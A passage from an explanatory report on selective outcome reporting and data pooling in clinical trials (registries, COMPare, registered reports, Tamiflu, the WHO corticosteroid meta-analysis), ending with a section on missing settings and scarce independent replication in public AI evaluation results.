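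The CONSORT guideline allows a changed outcome as long as the article declares and explains it, and a change isn't always a sign of misconduct. In the eight studies that examined whether changes favoured a statistically significant result, a median of 50% did. The true share was probably higher, because in many cases nobody could tell which result the change had favoured. Eight of the nine studies that looked at industry funding found no clear link with changed outcomes.

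Some registry entries were no use for checking at all. In the median study, 15% had a missing or unclear primary outcome.

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether journals would correct these problems when told about them. They examined all 67 trials published over six weeks in late 2015 by five leading medical journals listed as endorsing CONSORT. They took each trial's planned outcomes from a protocol dated before the trial started or, if they couldn't find one, from the registry entry from before the start. They then searched the article and its appendices for every planned outcome and noted any new ones. If the trial's authors had declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported.

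The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without declaring them as new. The team found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials (87%) and sent the journal a letter about each trial. The 87% figure overstates the problem because it includes trials with discrepancies only in minor outcomes. Thirteen trials (19%) had a more serious discrepancy, at least one missing primary outcome.

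The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected all 20 it received, and *JAMA* rejected all 11. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, but took five months on average. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* put all seven of theirs online.

Several editors rejected the standard itself. The *New England Journal* replied that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT and lacked the space for every planned outcome, although its articles included an average of 2.9 undeclared new outcomes per trial. *JAMA* considered inaccurate registry entries mainly a problem for the people who run the registries. The editors of *Annals* argued that no trial is perfectly designed at the outset, and that they had found nothing that would change how readers should interpret the trials. They may have been right about those trials, but readers can't judge this unless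 they know that an outcome has changed.

Editors also disputed the team's accuracy. The *New England Journal* gave reporters a list of six supposed errors in the assessment of one trial, and Goldacre and colleagues rejected all six. In one case, they say, the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment. The team admitted to two mistakes among 756 discrepancies. The team was defending its own work, but it had put its assessment of every outcome online for anyone to check.

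The letters led to few corrections. The *BMJ* corrected one trial report, and *Annals* corrected a statement about access to a protocol. *Annals* also began requiring authors to submit their protocols for publication with the article, although it told journalists that it had already planned to do so.

### Large heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) is the best-known evidence that registration changes results. It covers large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Such a large difference would very rarely occur by chance.

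Kaplan and Irvin suspect that registration was responsible, because it tied researchers to the primary outcome they had registered. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, which supports this explanation. If the researchers had been able to choose their main result afterwards, about half of the later trials might have counted as successes, much as in the earlier period.

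However, none of the earlier trials had registered before publication and all of the later ones had, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of any other change around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one alternative explanation, that later trials compared new treatments with effective drugs instead of placebos. The share using a placebo rose only slightly, from 60% to 64%.

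Other explanations remain. Ordinary care for heart disease had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become much more involved in designing and running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge both points and say that their design does not allow causal conclusions. They also do not show that the earlier researchers switched outcomes. Showing this would require the original protocols.

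The timing of registration is another problem. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it entered the registry before its results were published. Their table shows that 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public. Most of the researchers therefore probably registered partway through their trials. They may have done so before they saw any results, but their entries are weak evidence of the original plan.

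Very large trials also often fail to find a benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 such trials from many areas of medicine, and only 33 significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. The 57% success rate before 2000 may therefore be the more unusual of Kaplan and Irvin's two figures. Selective reporting could explain it, or researchers may have been testing unusually good treatments at the time.

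### Registered and unregistered trials compared

Comparing registered and unregistered trials from roughly the same years avoids some of these problems. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* (Rasmussen, Lee and Bero, 2009) did this for 25 cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2005. Cancer researchers had adopted registration early, partly because it helped them recruit patients. Of the 137 articles in the sample, 54 covered trials registered before the year their results first appeared, and 83 covered other trials.

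Rasmussen and colleagues expected registered trials to produce fewer favourable results, but found no such difference. After adjustment for factors such as sample size and funding, the odds of a favourable result were 1.29 times as high for registered trials, with a confidence interval from 0.54 to 3.08. Registration could therefore have nearly halved the odds or tripled them. The researchers had planned the study to detect a fall from 75% to 50% in the share of favourable results, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. All the drugs had won approval, so many of the favourable results were probably genuine. The study is good evidence against an effect as large as the one in the heart trials, but not against a modest one.

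In other fields, so few researchers register in time that there is little to compare. *Trial registration and selective outcome reporting in 585 clinical trials* (Riemer, Kranke and colleagues, 2021) covers trials of drugs that prevent nausea and vomiting after surgery. Researchers had registered 75 of the 334 trials published from 2004 onwards, but only 27 of these before enrolling patients. They had switched the primary outcome in ten of the 27 and kept it in 11, and the registry entries for the other six were too incomplete to check. In eight of the ten, at least one change favoured a significant result. There was no reliable record of the original plan for the other 307 trials, so nobody knows whether researchers switched outcomes more or less often in those.

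Registered trials in this sample did seem better in other ways. Based on features such as random assignment and blinding, reviewers rated 64% of them as having a low overall risk of bias, compared with 28% of unregistered trials. But trials registered late scored about as well as trials registered on time, and registering a trial already under way cannot have improved how researchers set it up. It is more likely that careful researchers both run better trials and register them more often.

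*Clinical trial registration was associated with lower risk of bias* (Lindsley, Fusco and colleagues, 2022) covered a larger sample of 1,177 trials from 100 Cochrane reviews. The Cochrane reviewers had rated each trial's risk of bias as low, high or unclear in up to six areas. In five of the six, including selective reporting, registered trials were more likely to be rated low risk. Trials registered on time also had better ratings than those registered late in three areas, including blinding. This fits less well with the idea that registration merely identifies careful researchers. For selective reporting, however, the difference was not statistically significant.

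Registered trials' apparent advantage in selective reporting depends on how the unclear ratings are treated. Reviewers rated 44% of unregistered trials unclear, but only 17% of registered ones. When Lindsley and colleagues left out the unclear ratings, the link between registration and selective reporting disappeared. When they grouped unclear ratings with low ones, registered trials came out worse. The simplest explanation is that a registry entry gives reviewers something to check, so they can clear some trials and find selective reporting in others. This is evidence that registration exposes selective reporting, but it doesn't show that registered researchers do it less.

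### Journals that decide before the results exist

A registered report is a stronger form of registration that binds the journal as well as the researcher. *Practical routes to preregistration* describes the procedure. Researchers submit their question, methods and analysis plan before collecting any data. Reviewers may ask for changes, and if they are satisfied, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. Later changes must be minor and need the editor's approval. The researchers can add analyses at the end but cannot replace the planned ones. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals have since adopted it.

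This removes two motives for selective reporting, because a disappointing result can't prevent publication and a more exciting one wouldn't make it more likely. The editor also has the agreed plan to compare with the finished article.

Positive findings are much rarer in registered reports than in ordinary papers. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

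The obvious objection is that researchers choose which format to use. Guaranteed publication is most valuable to those who expect a negative result, for instance because they are repeating a study they doubt. Registered reports might therefore have fewer positive results because their hypotheses are less often true, even if the format had no effect on researchers' honesty.

Simple arithmetic suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. Suppose that a share *p* of the hypotheses are true, that a study detects a true effect with probability *w* (its statistical power), and that 5% of studies of false hypotheses give a false alarm. If researchers report everything, then:

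share of positive results = *p* × *w* + (1 − *p*) × 0.05

If half of the hypotheses are true and the power is 80%, about 43% of the results should be positive, which is close to the figure for registered reports. To reach the 96% found in ordinary papers, almost all of the hypotheses would need to be true and the studies would have to almost never miss an effect. Even if every hypothesis were true, 80% power would give only 80% positive results. Self-selection might explain a low rate in registered reports, but it doesn't explain the high rate in ordinary papers.

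Some evidence also suggests that registered reports are not just dull studies of unlikely ideas. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment where 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. In half of the pairs, the two papers shared a lead author or a journal. The raters found the registered reports more rigorous and no less novel or creative. This makes self-selection less plausible as the main explanation but does not rule it out, since the same author may send safe and risky ideas to different places.

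*Preregistration in practice* summarises two other comparisons with smaller differences. In both, researchers grouped registered reports with ordinary preregistered studies, which journals do not promise in advance to publish. Schäfer and Schwarz found positive results in 64% of preregistered papers and 79% of others, and Toth and colleagues found 48% and 66%. These gaps of 15 and 18 points are smaller than the 52 points that Scheel and colleagues found, partly because the papers without preregistration in these samples had fewer positive results to begin with. In all three comparisons, positive results were less common among preregistered papers, but the size of the difference depends on which papers researchers select and how they count results.

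In the mid-1970s, the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which published research on supposed psychic abilities, began reviewing some studies before their data were collected. *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) compared these with the journal's other studies over 17 years and concluded that the practice had probably helped to reduce questionable research methods, but called the evidence circumstantial. A more convincing test would assign studies at random to registered reports or the standard format, or at least match them closely. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O’Mahony, 2023) set out to build a database of matched pairs because there was still relatively little evidence on whether registered reports worked. Major medical journals have been slow to adopt them, so most of the evidence comes from psychology.

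### The work of checking

Registration makes selective reporting detectable. Without a dated record of the original plans, Jones and Goldacre could not have found the changed outcomes, and more than 300 of the nausea studies could not be checked because they lacked one. But Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours to check each trial, and at least three people reviewed each outcome. The *New England Journal* replied, in part, that any interested reader could compare the article with the registry and the protocol. Few readers will spend hours doing so, and only about a third of the peer reviewers surveyed by Mathieu and colleagues had looked at the registry entry.

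Journals could check for discrepancies with less effort than outsiders. An editor who notices a possible discrepancy can ask the authors to explain it, whereas Goldacre's team had to be almost certain before sending a letter. Editors can also require a correction before publication, when the authors still need their approval.

The antidepressant trials show how much checking can matter. FDA staff compared the results with the original protocols, so a company gained nothing by choosing a better-looking outcome afterwards. In the journals, the same trials appeared almost uniformly successful.

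Articles may also match their registry entries more closely in journals that require registration. *Empirical evidence for outcome reporting bias in randomized clinical trials of acupuncture* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2015) compared 71 articles with their registry entries. The primary outcome differed in 34% of articles in journals that required registration and in 58% of articles in other journals. The samples were small, and careful researchers may prefer strict journals, so the requirement itself may have had less effect than these figures suggest. Journals also enforced it poorly. Of the 36 articles in the wider sample that gave no registration number, half had appeared in journals that required one.

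## What made trial results possible to pool, and what still prevented it?

Reviewers can learn from a registry entry that a trial took place and what its researchers planned to measure. To pool the trial with others, they also need its estimate and standard error, and the outcome has to match what the other trials measured. Since the 1990s, medical researchers and regulators have introduced checklists for articles, agreed lists of outcomes, standard tables, data formats and systems for sharing patients' records. Each solved part of the problem, but the most complete and best organised information went to regulators, who for a long time kept it from outside reviewers.

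### Checklists for journal articles

The CONSORT guideline dates from 1996, and *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is its fourth version. The guideline consists of a checklist and a diagram showing how many patients entered the trial, dropped out and remained for the analysis. Authors who follow it explain, for example, how they chose the sample size and assigned patients at random. They also describe allocation concealment, which means keeping the staff who enrol patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. A reviewer needs these details to decide whether a trial is sound enough to include in a meta-analysis.

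By 2012, more than 600 journals had endorsed the CONSORT reporting guideline. That year, *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 50 evaluations of its effect, covering 16,604 trials. The review compared journals that endorsed the guideline with journals that didn't, on 26 checklist items and a total score. Endorsing journals did better on 25 of these 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant for only five. The largest of the five was for allocation concealment. The share of trials that described it adequately was 81% higher in endorsing journals, so if the share in other journals were 30%, it would be about 54% in endorsing ones. Authors described the treatments equally well in both groups.

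None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment, so better journals may have been more likely to endorse the guideline. The comparison is also weak evidence of what a strict rule could achieve. A journal counted as an endorser even if it only recommended CONSORT in its instructions to authors, and the reviewers could not find out which journals checked compliance. They concluded that reporting remained inadequate even in endorsing journals.

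A checklist also can't make trials measure the same thing. Two articles on a painkiller could satisfy every item, but a reviewer still couldn't pool their results if one trial measured pain and the other measured sleep.

### Agreed measures for each disease

A core outcome set is a list of outcomes that every trial in a field should measure and report, though researchers can add others. It makes trials comparable, and it makes selective reporting easier to notice because readers know which results to expect.

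Specialists in rheumatoid arthritis were among the first to agree on a core outcome set. According to *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to developing such sets, their list dates from 1994 and followed a 1992 conference on outcome measures in rheumatology. It has seven outcomes, plus an eighth for trials that last a year or more. Kirkham, Boers and colleagues (2013), in *Outcome measures in rheumatoid arthritis randomised trials over the last 50 years*, examined 350 trials, including many from before the list existed. Researchers had measured the full set in 100 of them, or 29%. The share rose over time, reaching 60% to 70% by 2009. Three other studies, covering different periods between 2002 and 2019, found uptake of just over 80%.

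Few other fields have come close. Hughes, Clarke and Williamson (2021), in *A systematic review finds Core Outcome Set uptake varies widely*, searched for studies of how often trials used 337 published core sets and found such studies for only 17 sets, or 5%. The share of trials that measured a full set ranged from 82% for rheumatoid arthritis to none for gout. For eight of the 11 sets with a figure for full uptake, at least one study found it was 20% or less. Most of the studies included trials from the year the set was published or earlier, which could hardly have used it, so recent uptake is probably somewhat higher.

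Partial use helps with some outcomes and not others. Of 156 trials of opioids for chronic pain, 99% measured pain but only 7% measured interpersonal functioning. A reviewer could pool the effect on pain from almost all the trials, but the effect on patients' relationships from only about 11.

In one study, most researchers who had not measured the full set said they had not known about it when they designed their trial. Other suggested reasons were that patients had too little say in choosing the outcomes, or that some outcomes cost too much to measure. In four studies, the problem was that the set named an outcome but did not specify how to measure it. For example, researchers might agree to measure physical function but use questionnaires with different scales.

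Publishing a core set is also easier than getting people to use it. Specialists had produced 364 sets by the end of 2018, and by March 2020 they had registered plans for 267 more. Hughes and colleagues warn that developing sets nobody uses is itself a waste of research effort. Checking uptake need not take much work. For rheumatoid arthritis, a search of planned outcomes on ClinicalTrials.gov put uptake at 77%, close to the 81% that researchers found by also reading the trials' results. Counting citations is much less reliable. *Citation analysis did not provide a reliable assessment of core outcome set* reports that only 25 of Kirkham's 350 trials cited a core set, a quarter of the number that measured one.

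### Results tables in the registry

Sponsors report results to ClinicalTrials.gov through a form with separate fields for the number of patients in each group, the result for each outcome, and the side effects. A missing standard deviation leaves an empty field, which is easier to notice than an omission in an article.

In *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov*, Riveros, Dechartres and colleagues (2013) randomly sampled 594 drug trials with results in the registry and found that half had no journal article. For 202 of the trials that did have one, they checked whether the registry and the article each gave the information needed for a meta-analysis.

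| Information | Trials with it in the registry | Trials with it in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Serious side effects in each group | 99% | 63% |
| Number of patients analysed in each group | 96% | 88% |
| Spread or precision of the main result, if it was an average | 96% | 64% |
| Number of events, if the main result was a yes-or-no outcome | 55% | 66% |
| Number of people assessed for eligibility | 1% | 65% |

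The registry reported side effects and measures of spread, such as the standard deviation, much better than the articles did, but the articles described more fully how researchers recruited patients. Someone pooling these trials would therefore want both sources. The sample left out trials whose sponsors had ignored the reporting rules, so it shows only how good the registry's tables are when sponsors fill them in.

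The effect of adding a field is clearest for deaths. *Assessing the Completeness of Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* (2026) compared registry entries and articles for trials of knee replacement. Before the Final Rule of 2017 made a table of deaths compulsory, 38% of registry entries omitted whether anyone had died. Afterwards, only one entry omitted this. The rule did not apply to journals, and 78% of the later articles still left deaths out.

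Even a completed form can leave results incomparable. Riveros and colleagues could not compare the main result in the registry with the one in the article for 96 of the 202 trials. Usually one source lacked a figure, but in nine trials the two sources reported different quantities. For example, one trial's registry entry gave the patients' average score at the end, while the article gave the average change since the start. If a single team can report its main result in two ways that don't match, independent teams will produce such mismatches more often.

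### Data formats for the regulator

Regulators receive much more than summary tables and have gone furthest in standardizing what they receive. The Clinical Data Interchange Standards Consortium (CDISC), a non-profit, develops formats for trial data. One format, SDTM, sets how sponsors arrange the data they collected. For example, every sponsor puts side effects in a table called AE and records each patient's sex in a column called SEX, using the same codes. Another format, ADaM, covers the datasets that statisticians prepare for analysis.

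The FDA requires these formats in applications to sell a drug, for studies that started after 17 December 2016, according to *A CDISC Implementation Maturity Model* (2026). Japan's regulator has a similar rule. In *Navigating data standards in public health*, a CDISC representative explains that the formats make data from several studies easier to merge. Without them, an analyst must first work out what each column in each trial's files means, and may get it wrong.

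To pool data on side effects, analysts need a shared vocabulary as well as a shared table, because patients and doctors describe the same problem in different words. Drug companies use the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), which sorts terms into five levels. If a patient reports "feeling queasy", a coder files it under the preferred term "nausea", which belongs to the broad class of gastrointestinal disorders. An analyst can then count all cases of nausea across trials, or all gastrointestinal problems. The vocabulary can't correct for differences in how researchers collect the reports. Researchers who ask every patient about nausea each week will record more of it than those who wait for patients to complain.

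These formats spread because regulators required them, and few people outside the drug industry use them. *A Pragmatic Method to Integrate Data From Preexisting Cohort Studies* reports that drug companies and the contractors who run trials for them make up 34% of CDISC's members, while academic research organisations make up 7%. Most researchers know CDISC, if at all, as a tool for regulatory submissions.

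The formats also standardize the data more than the results of analyses. *Rethinking clinical study data* argues that these results need their own standard data model. This would help reviewers outside the agencies, who usually work from results without seeing the underlying data.

Along with the data, companies send regulators a clinical study report on each trial, the fullest account of how they planned and ran it and what they found. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* describes an analysis by IQWiG, Germany's institute for assessing medicines, of how completely 268 studies were reported. The analysis looked for 12 essential items, such as the method of random assignment, the primary outcome and the side effects. Study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items, registry entries on 51% and journal articles on 46%. IQWiG had a study report for only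 101 of the studies.

Reviewers without the institute's influence had even less access. Companies and regulators had long treated study reports as confidential, although these held the information that would have been easiest to pool. Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar complained about this secrecy in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (2012), after they failed to get a set of reports from the drug company Roche.

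### Tamiflu before and after the study reports

Doshi and colleagues wanted the reports on oseltamivir, a flu drug that Roche sells as Tamiflu. European governments stockpiled it during the 2009 flu outbreak, partly because they hoped it would prevent serious complications such as pneumonia. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* explains that belief in the drug rested on trials published only as part of a meta-analysis sponsored by Roche. Journal readers could see the pooled result but could not examine the trials behind it.

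The trials were also poorly suited to the question. *The Value of Neuraminidase Inhibitors for the Prevention and Treatment*, a review of earlier reviews, notes that researchers designed the trials to measure how quickly symptoms eased, mostly in healthy adults. Complications were a secondary outcome, and the trials were too small to give clear answers about hospital admissions or deaths. Because of the weaknesses in the company's meta-analysis, a Cochrane team that included Doshi decided to ignore journal articles and work only from study reports.

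It took years to get the reports. For *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (2014), Jefferson, Jones and colleagues obtained 107 reports on Tamiflu and a similar drug, zanamivir, from the European Medicines Agency and the two manufacturers. Their main analysis of Tamiflu covered 20 trials with 9,623 participants.

In adults, the drug shortened the time until symptoms first eased from 7 days to 6.3, a difference of 16.8 hours. It had no significant effect on hospital admissions, and the confidence interval ran from a reduction of about 0.9 percentage points to an increase of about 0.8. It caused nausea in an extra 3.7% of adults and vomiting in an extra 4.6%. When people took it to prevent flu, it raised the rate of psychiatric side effects by about 1 percentage point.

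Tamiflu appeared to prevent one case of pneumonia for every 100 adults treated, but patients had reported these cases themselves and nobody had confirmed them. In the five trials that used a more detailed form for diagnosing pneumonia, the effect was not significant. No trial had defined pneumonia or any other complication. Jefferson and colleagues concluded that the trials did not settle whether the drug prevents complications.

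With the study reports included, it was no longer clear that treatment reduced complications, though a small benefit for symptoms remained. The reports could not make up for the researchers' failure to define pneumonia before the trials. Half of the Tamiflu trials also still had a high risk of bias in how researchers assigned patients to groups, because the reports did not describe the process adequately.

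According to *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, the Cochrane team and researchers sponsored by Roche agree that oseltamivir shortens symptoms by up to a day in healthy people, but they still disagree about how it works. Observational studies, which compare patients who were and weren't prescribed the drug, suggest that it reduces deaths among the severely ill. However, the two groups may differ in other ways, and no set of randomised trials has tested this effect. *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, a 2023 meta-analysis, combined the study reports with newer trials. It cautions that the trials diagnosed flu in different ways and that few of the patients were at much risk of going to hospital, problems that full access to the old trials did not remove.

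### Sharing patients' data

Reviewers who have the records of individual patients can apply one definition to every trial, or check whether a treatment works better in older people even if the original researchers never did. Several organisations now offer such data. *Sharing individual participant data* describes a range of arrangements, from files that anyone can download to systems where researchers send in their analysis and never see the data. Most commonly, researchers submit a proposal, a committee approves it, and they sign an agreement on how they will use the data. Some platforms then let them download the files. Others keep the files in a secure area, which protects patients' privacy better but makes it difficult to combine trials from two platforms.

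Demand for shared trial data has been modest. BioLINCC, a US government collection that began in 2000, grew to include data from 100 trials with almost 350,000 participants. *Data sharing in clinical trials* reports that BioLINCC received 370 requests up to 2016, or about 22 a year, and that 30% of them led to at least one publication. Some later requests may have led to publications after the count.

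Company data have had a similar reception. Drug companies including GSK, Novartis and Bayer set up a platform called ClinicalStudyDataRequest with research groups outside the industry. In their response to the *Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency's "Consultation on proposals for legislative changes"*, British trial specialists noted that the platform had received fewer requests than expected, and that some researchers never opened the data after getting permission. Companies can also refuse requests for their data, both on ClinicalStudyDataRequest and on Vivli, a newer non-profit platform. Vivli received more than 200 requests in 2020, but by December nobody had published a study using its COVID-19 data, according to *Clinical Trial Data Sharing for COVID-19–Related Research*. Researchers had had only a few months to get permission, run an analysis and publish it.

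These figures suggest that making data available is only the first step. Researchers must also know that the data exist, get permission to use them, and have the time and skill to analyse someone else's files. Sharing can still be useful, since one reanalysis can overturn a widely held belief.

Sharing also costs money, although less once a system is in place. The US National Cancer Institute spent about $130,000 and a year adapting its platform, originally built for two large cancer screening trials, to take in other studies. Adding the next study cost about $17,000 and took three months.

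### Steroids for severe COVID-19

Checklists, results tables and data sharing help reviewers who start after the trials have finished, when it is too late to change what the researchers measured. Reviewers may also already know some of the results, which can bias their choices, including when to do the review, according to *A framework for prospective, adaptive meta-analysis (FAME) of aggregate data*. In a prospective meta-analysis, researchers choose the trials, the question and the method of analysis before they know the results. If planning starts early enough, the trial teams can also agree to collect the same outcomes, as four teams studying childhood obesity prevention did in *Quantifying the advantages of conducting a prospective meta-analysis (PMA)*.

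The World Health Organization coordinated a prospective meta-analysis in 2020 to find out whether corticosteroids, cheap drugs that reduce inflammation, prevent deaths from severe COVID-19. Several teams were already running trials, but most were too small to give a clear answer alone. *Corticosteroid therapy for critically ill patients with COVID-19* (Sterne, Diaz and colleagues, 2020) set out the plan.

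The reviewers began by searching four trial registries, including ClinicalTrials.gov and the Chinese registry, and asking research networks about other trials. Registration let the reviewers find trials that had not published anything. The main outcome was death from any cause within 28 days. Each team agreed to supply the number of patients who had and hadn't died in each treatment group, overall and for subgroups that the plan listed. The teams did not have to share individual patients' records. They also filled in a form about their methods so that the reviewers could judge the risk of bias in the same way for every trial.

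The plan also specified a main analysis that assumed a single true effect across trials, followed by a random-effects analysis. The reviewers defined a high dose in advance as anything stronger than 400 mg of hydrocortisone a day.

*Association Between Administration of Systemic Corticosteroids and Mortality Among Critically Ill Patients* (Sterne, Murthy and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of seven trials with 1,703 patients in 12 countries. Of the 678 patients who received steroids, 222 died (33%), compared with 425 of the 1,025 who received usual care or a placebo (41%). The pooled odds ratio was 0.66 (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.82), which means the odds of dying (deaths divided by survivors) were about a third lower with steroids. The trials' results largely agreed, with an I² of about 16%.

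The second analysis was less conclusive, with an odds ratio of 0.70 and a confidence interval from 0.48 to 1.01, which just included no benefit. The plan had already named the first analysis as the main one. Otherwise, readers might have suspected the team of choosing the method with the more impressive result after seeing these figures.

Pooling helped most with hydrocortisone. Its three trials had only 374 patients in total, and their combined interval, 0.43 to 1.12, was too wide to show a benefit. But their estimate of 0.69 was close to the 0.64 for dexamethasone, which had 1,282 patients, so doctors had some reason to think both drugs worked. The single trial of methylprednisolone had 47 patients and could show almost nothing.

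The results appeared on 2 September 2020, less than three months after the trials enrolled their last patients. NIHR Bristol BRC's *Analysis of seven trials finds that corticosteroids reduce risk of death* (2020) explains that the teams shared their results with each other and with the people writing treatment guidelines before publishing them. Journals then published the meta-analysis and three of the trials on the same day as the new international guidelines.

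The teams knew some of the results when they started. RECOVERY, the large British trial that provided most of the evidence on dexamethasone, had reported in June that the drug reduced deaths, and the summary of the plan came out in late August. The meta-analysis was therefore partly a confirmation of RECOVERY's finding. The pandemic also gave researchers an unusually strong reason to cooperate and share unpublished results.

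The choice of outcome also made pooling easier. Deaths can be counted without a questionnaire or diagnosis, and the trials counted them at similar times: five at 28 days, one at 21 and one at 30. Side effects were harder to pool because each team used its own definition of a serious one. Six trials recorded 64 serious events among 354 patients on steroids and 80 among 342 others. The difference is hard to interpret because an event that one team counted as serious might not have been counted by another.

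## Why do AI safety results from different evaluators not add up today?

Most published AI results lack the details needed to repeat or combine them, and two organisations rarely report results for the same test on the same model. Outsiders also can't tell how many results stay private. In 2026, two research projects collected large numbers of public results and counted the gaps. The results came mostly from capability tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, so the projects' figures are only indirect evidence about safety tests. But many of the same companies and independent testers publish both kinds of results, often using the same test harnesses.

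### Missing settings

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited 101,955 public results as they stood in June 2026. The results came from 30 organisations and covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Software gathered some of the results from leaderboards and the logs of common evaluation harnesses, and volunteers contributed others.

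The audit grouped these results into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a measure such as accuracy. In 48,698 of them (96.5%), the record lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. For an ordinary test, the record had to give only the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. For tests of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, it also had to give the harness, the plan for the run and the limits on it. No record of an agent test in the collection included the plan or the limits. An evaluator who reported the Capture the Flag exercise this way would leave out the limit of thirty messages.

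Some of these settings may be in a paper's appendix but not in the database. The audit therefore measures what an analyst can get from structured records, which is less than what evaluators knew or wrote down. But a record could pass the audit without giving the random seed or the hardware, so passing did not guarantee that anyone could reproduce the score.

Developers documented their tests even less thoroughly than independent evaluators did. The collection had results from both a developer and an independent evaluator for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while the independent entries included 16.6% of them on average.

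Reuel and colleagues also checked how many of the 28 fields in their reporting format they could fill for each benchmark. The median was three fields (10.7%). It was low partly because the project's software takes many of the fields from automatically written summaries, which only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, those with a summary had 93% of the fields filled, and the others had 11%.

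One of the 28 fields is for a link to a preregistration, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks. Some evaluators may still have written a plan in advance, since the format is new and leaves most decisions made before a test for other systems to record. But an analyst could not tell from the collection whether any of these 101,955 results followed a registered plan.

*Every Eval Ever*, which supplies the audit's data on test runs, describes a larger collection that covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks in 31 formats by May 2026. The table gives the share of entries that contain each piece of information, averaged so that every format counts equally.

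| Information | Share of entries that give it |
|---|---|
| Name of the model | 100% |
| Where the test data came from | 96% |
| Identifier of the measure | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Platform that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum length of an answer | 23% |

The number of samples matters most for meta-analysis, because an analyst needs either that number or a standard error to weight each result. The platform matters because the same model can give different answers when different companies host it.

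If each entry, rather than each format, counts equally, the platform is unknown in 98% of cases. The two figures differ so much because one source, the research-paper site alphaXiv, supplied 71% of the entries. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* blames model providers, saying they identified the platform just 2% of the time. That is not quite fair, because most of the entries come from research papers, and academics leave out the platform too.

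### Few second opinions

Pooling requires at least two results on the same question, and these are rare. In the audit, only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The true share may be a little lower, because the software sometimes counts a benchmark with two names as two benchmarks.

Only 0.8% of safety benchmarks had results from the developer alone, compared with 15.1% of agent benchmarks and 12.5% of general ones. This is encouraging, but it applies to public tests that anyone can download, such as those that check whether a model refuses harmful requests or produces abusive text. Developers run many of their tests for dangerous abilities on private tasks, and these tests appear in the collection only if somebody publishes and enters the results. A low rate of developer-only reporting also doesn't mean that outside evaluators checked each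 other's work.

Reuel and colleagues give two very different figures, from the same data, for how often parties report scores that differ by more than 5% of the measure's range. The figure is 7.2% for pairs with several reports and 51.9% for what they call multi-organisation metric groups.

The 7.2% refers to all pairs of a model and a benchmark with more than one reporting party. Of about 900 such pairs (1.8% of 49,865), about 65 had at least one clear disagreement. But two parties can report different measures for the same benchmark, such as overall accuracy and accuracy on a subset of the questions, which can't be compared. The 51.9% covers only cases where at least two organisations had scored the same model on the same benchmark with the same measure. In 94 of these 181 cases, the scores differed by more than the threshold.

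So at least 700 of the 900 pairs had no comparable scores, and the first calculation counts them as agreements. The second figure is a better guide to what happens when organisations measure the same thing, but its sample is small, and it isn't random because people choose which tests to repeat. It probably overrepresents popular benchmarks, and perhaps also surprising scores that somebody wanted to check.

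The audit's five-point threshold is also crude, because it is the same for every benchmark and ignores sampling error. If a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of task and two evaluators each test it on 100 such tasks drawn at random, chance alone would put their scores more than five points apart about 43% of the time. On a benchmark with 12,000 questions, a four-point gap would almost certainly be real, but the audit would not flag it. A fixed threshold works particularly badly for safety tests. If one evaluator found that a model complied with 1% of harmful requests and another found 5%, the audit would count the two results as agreeing, even though the second rate is five times the first.

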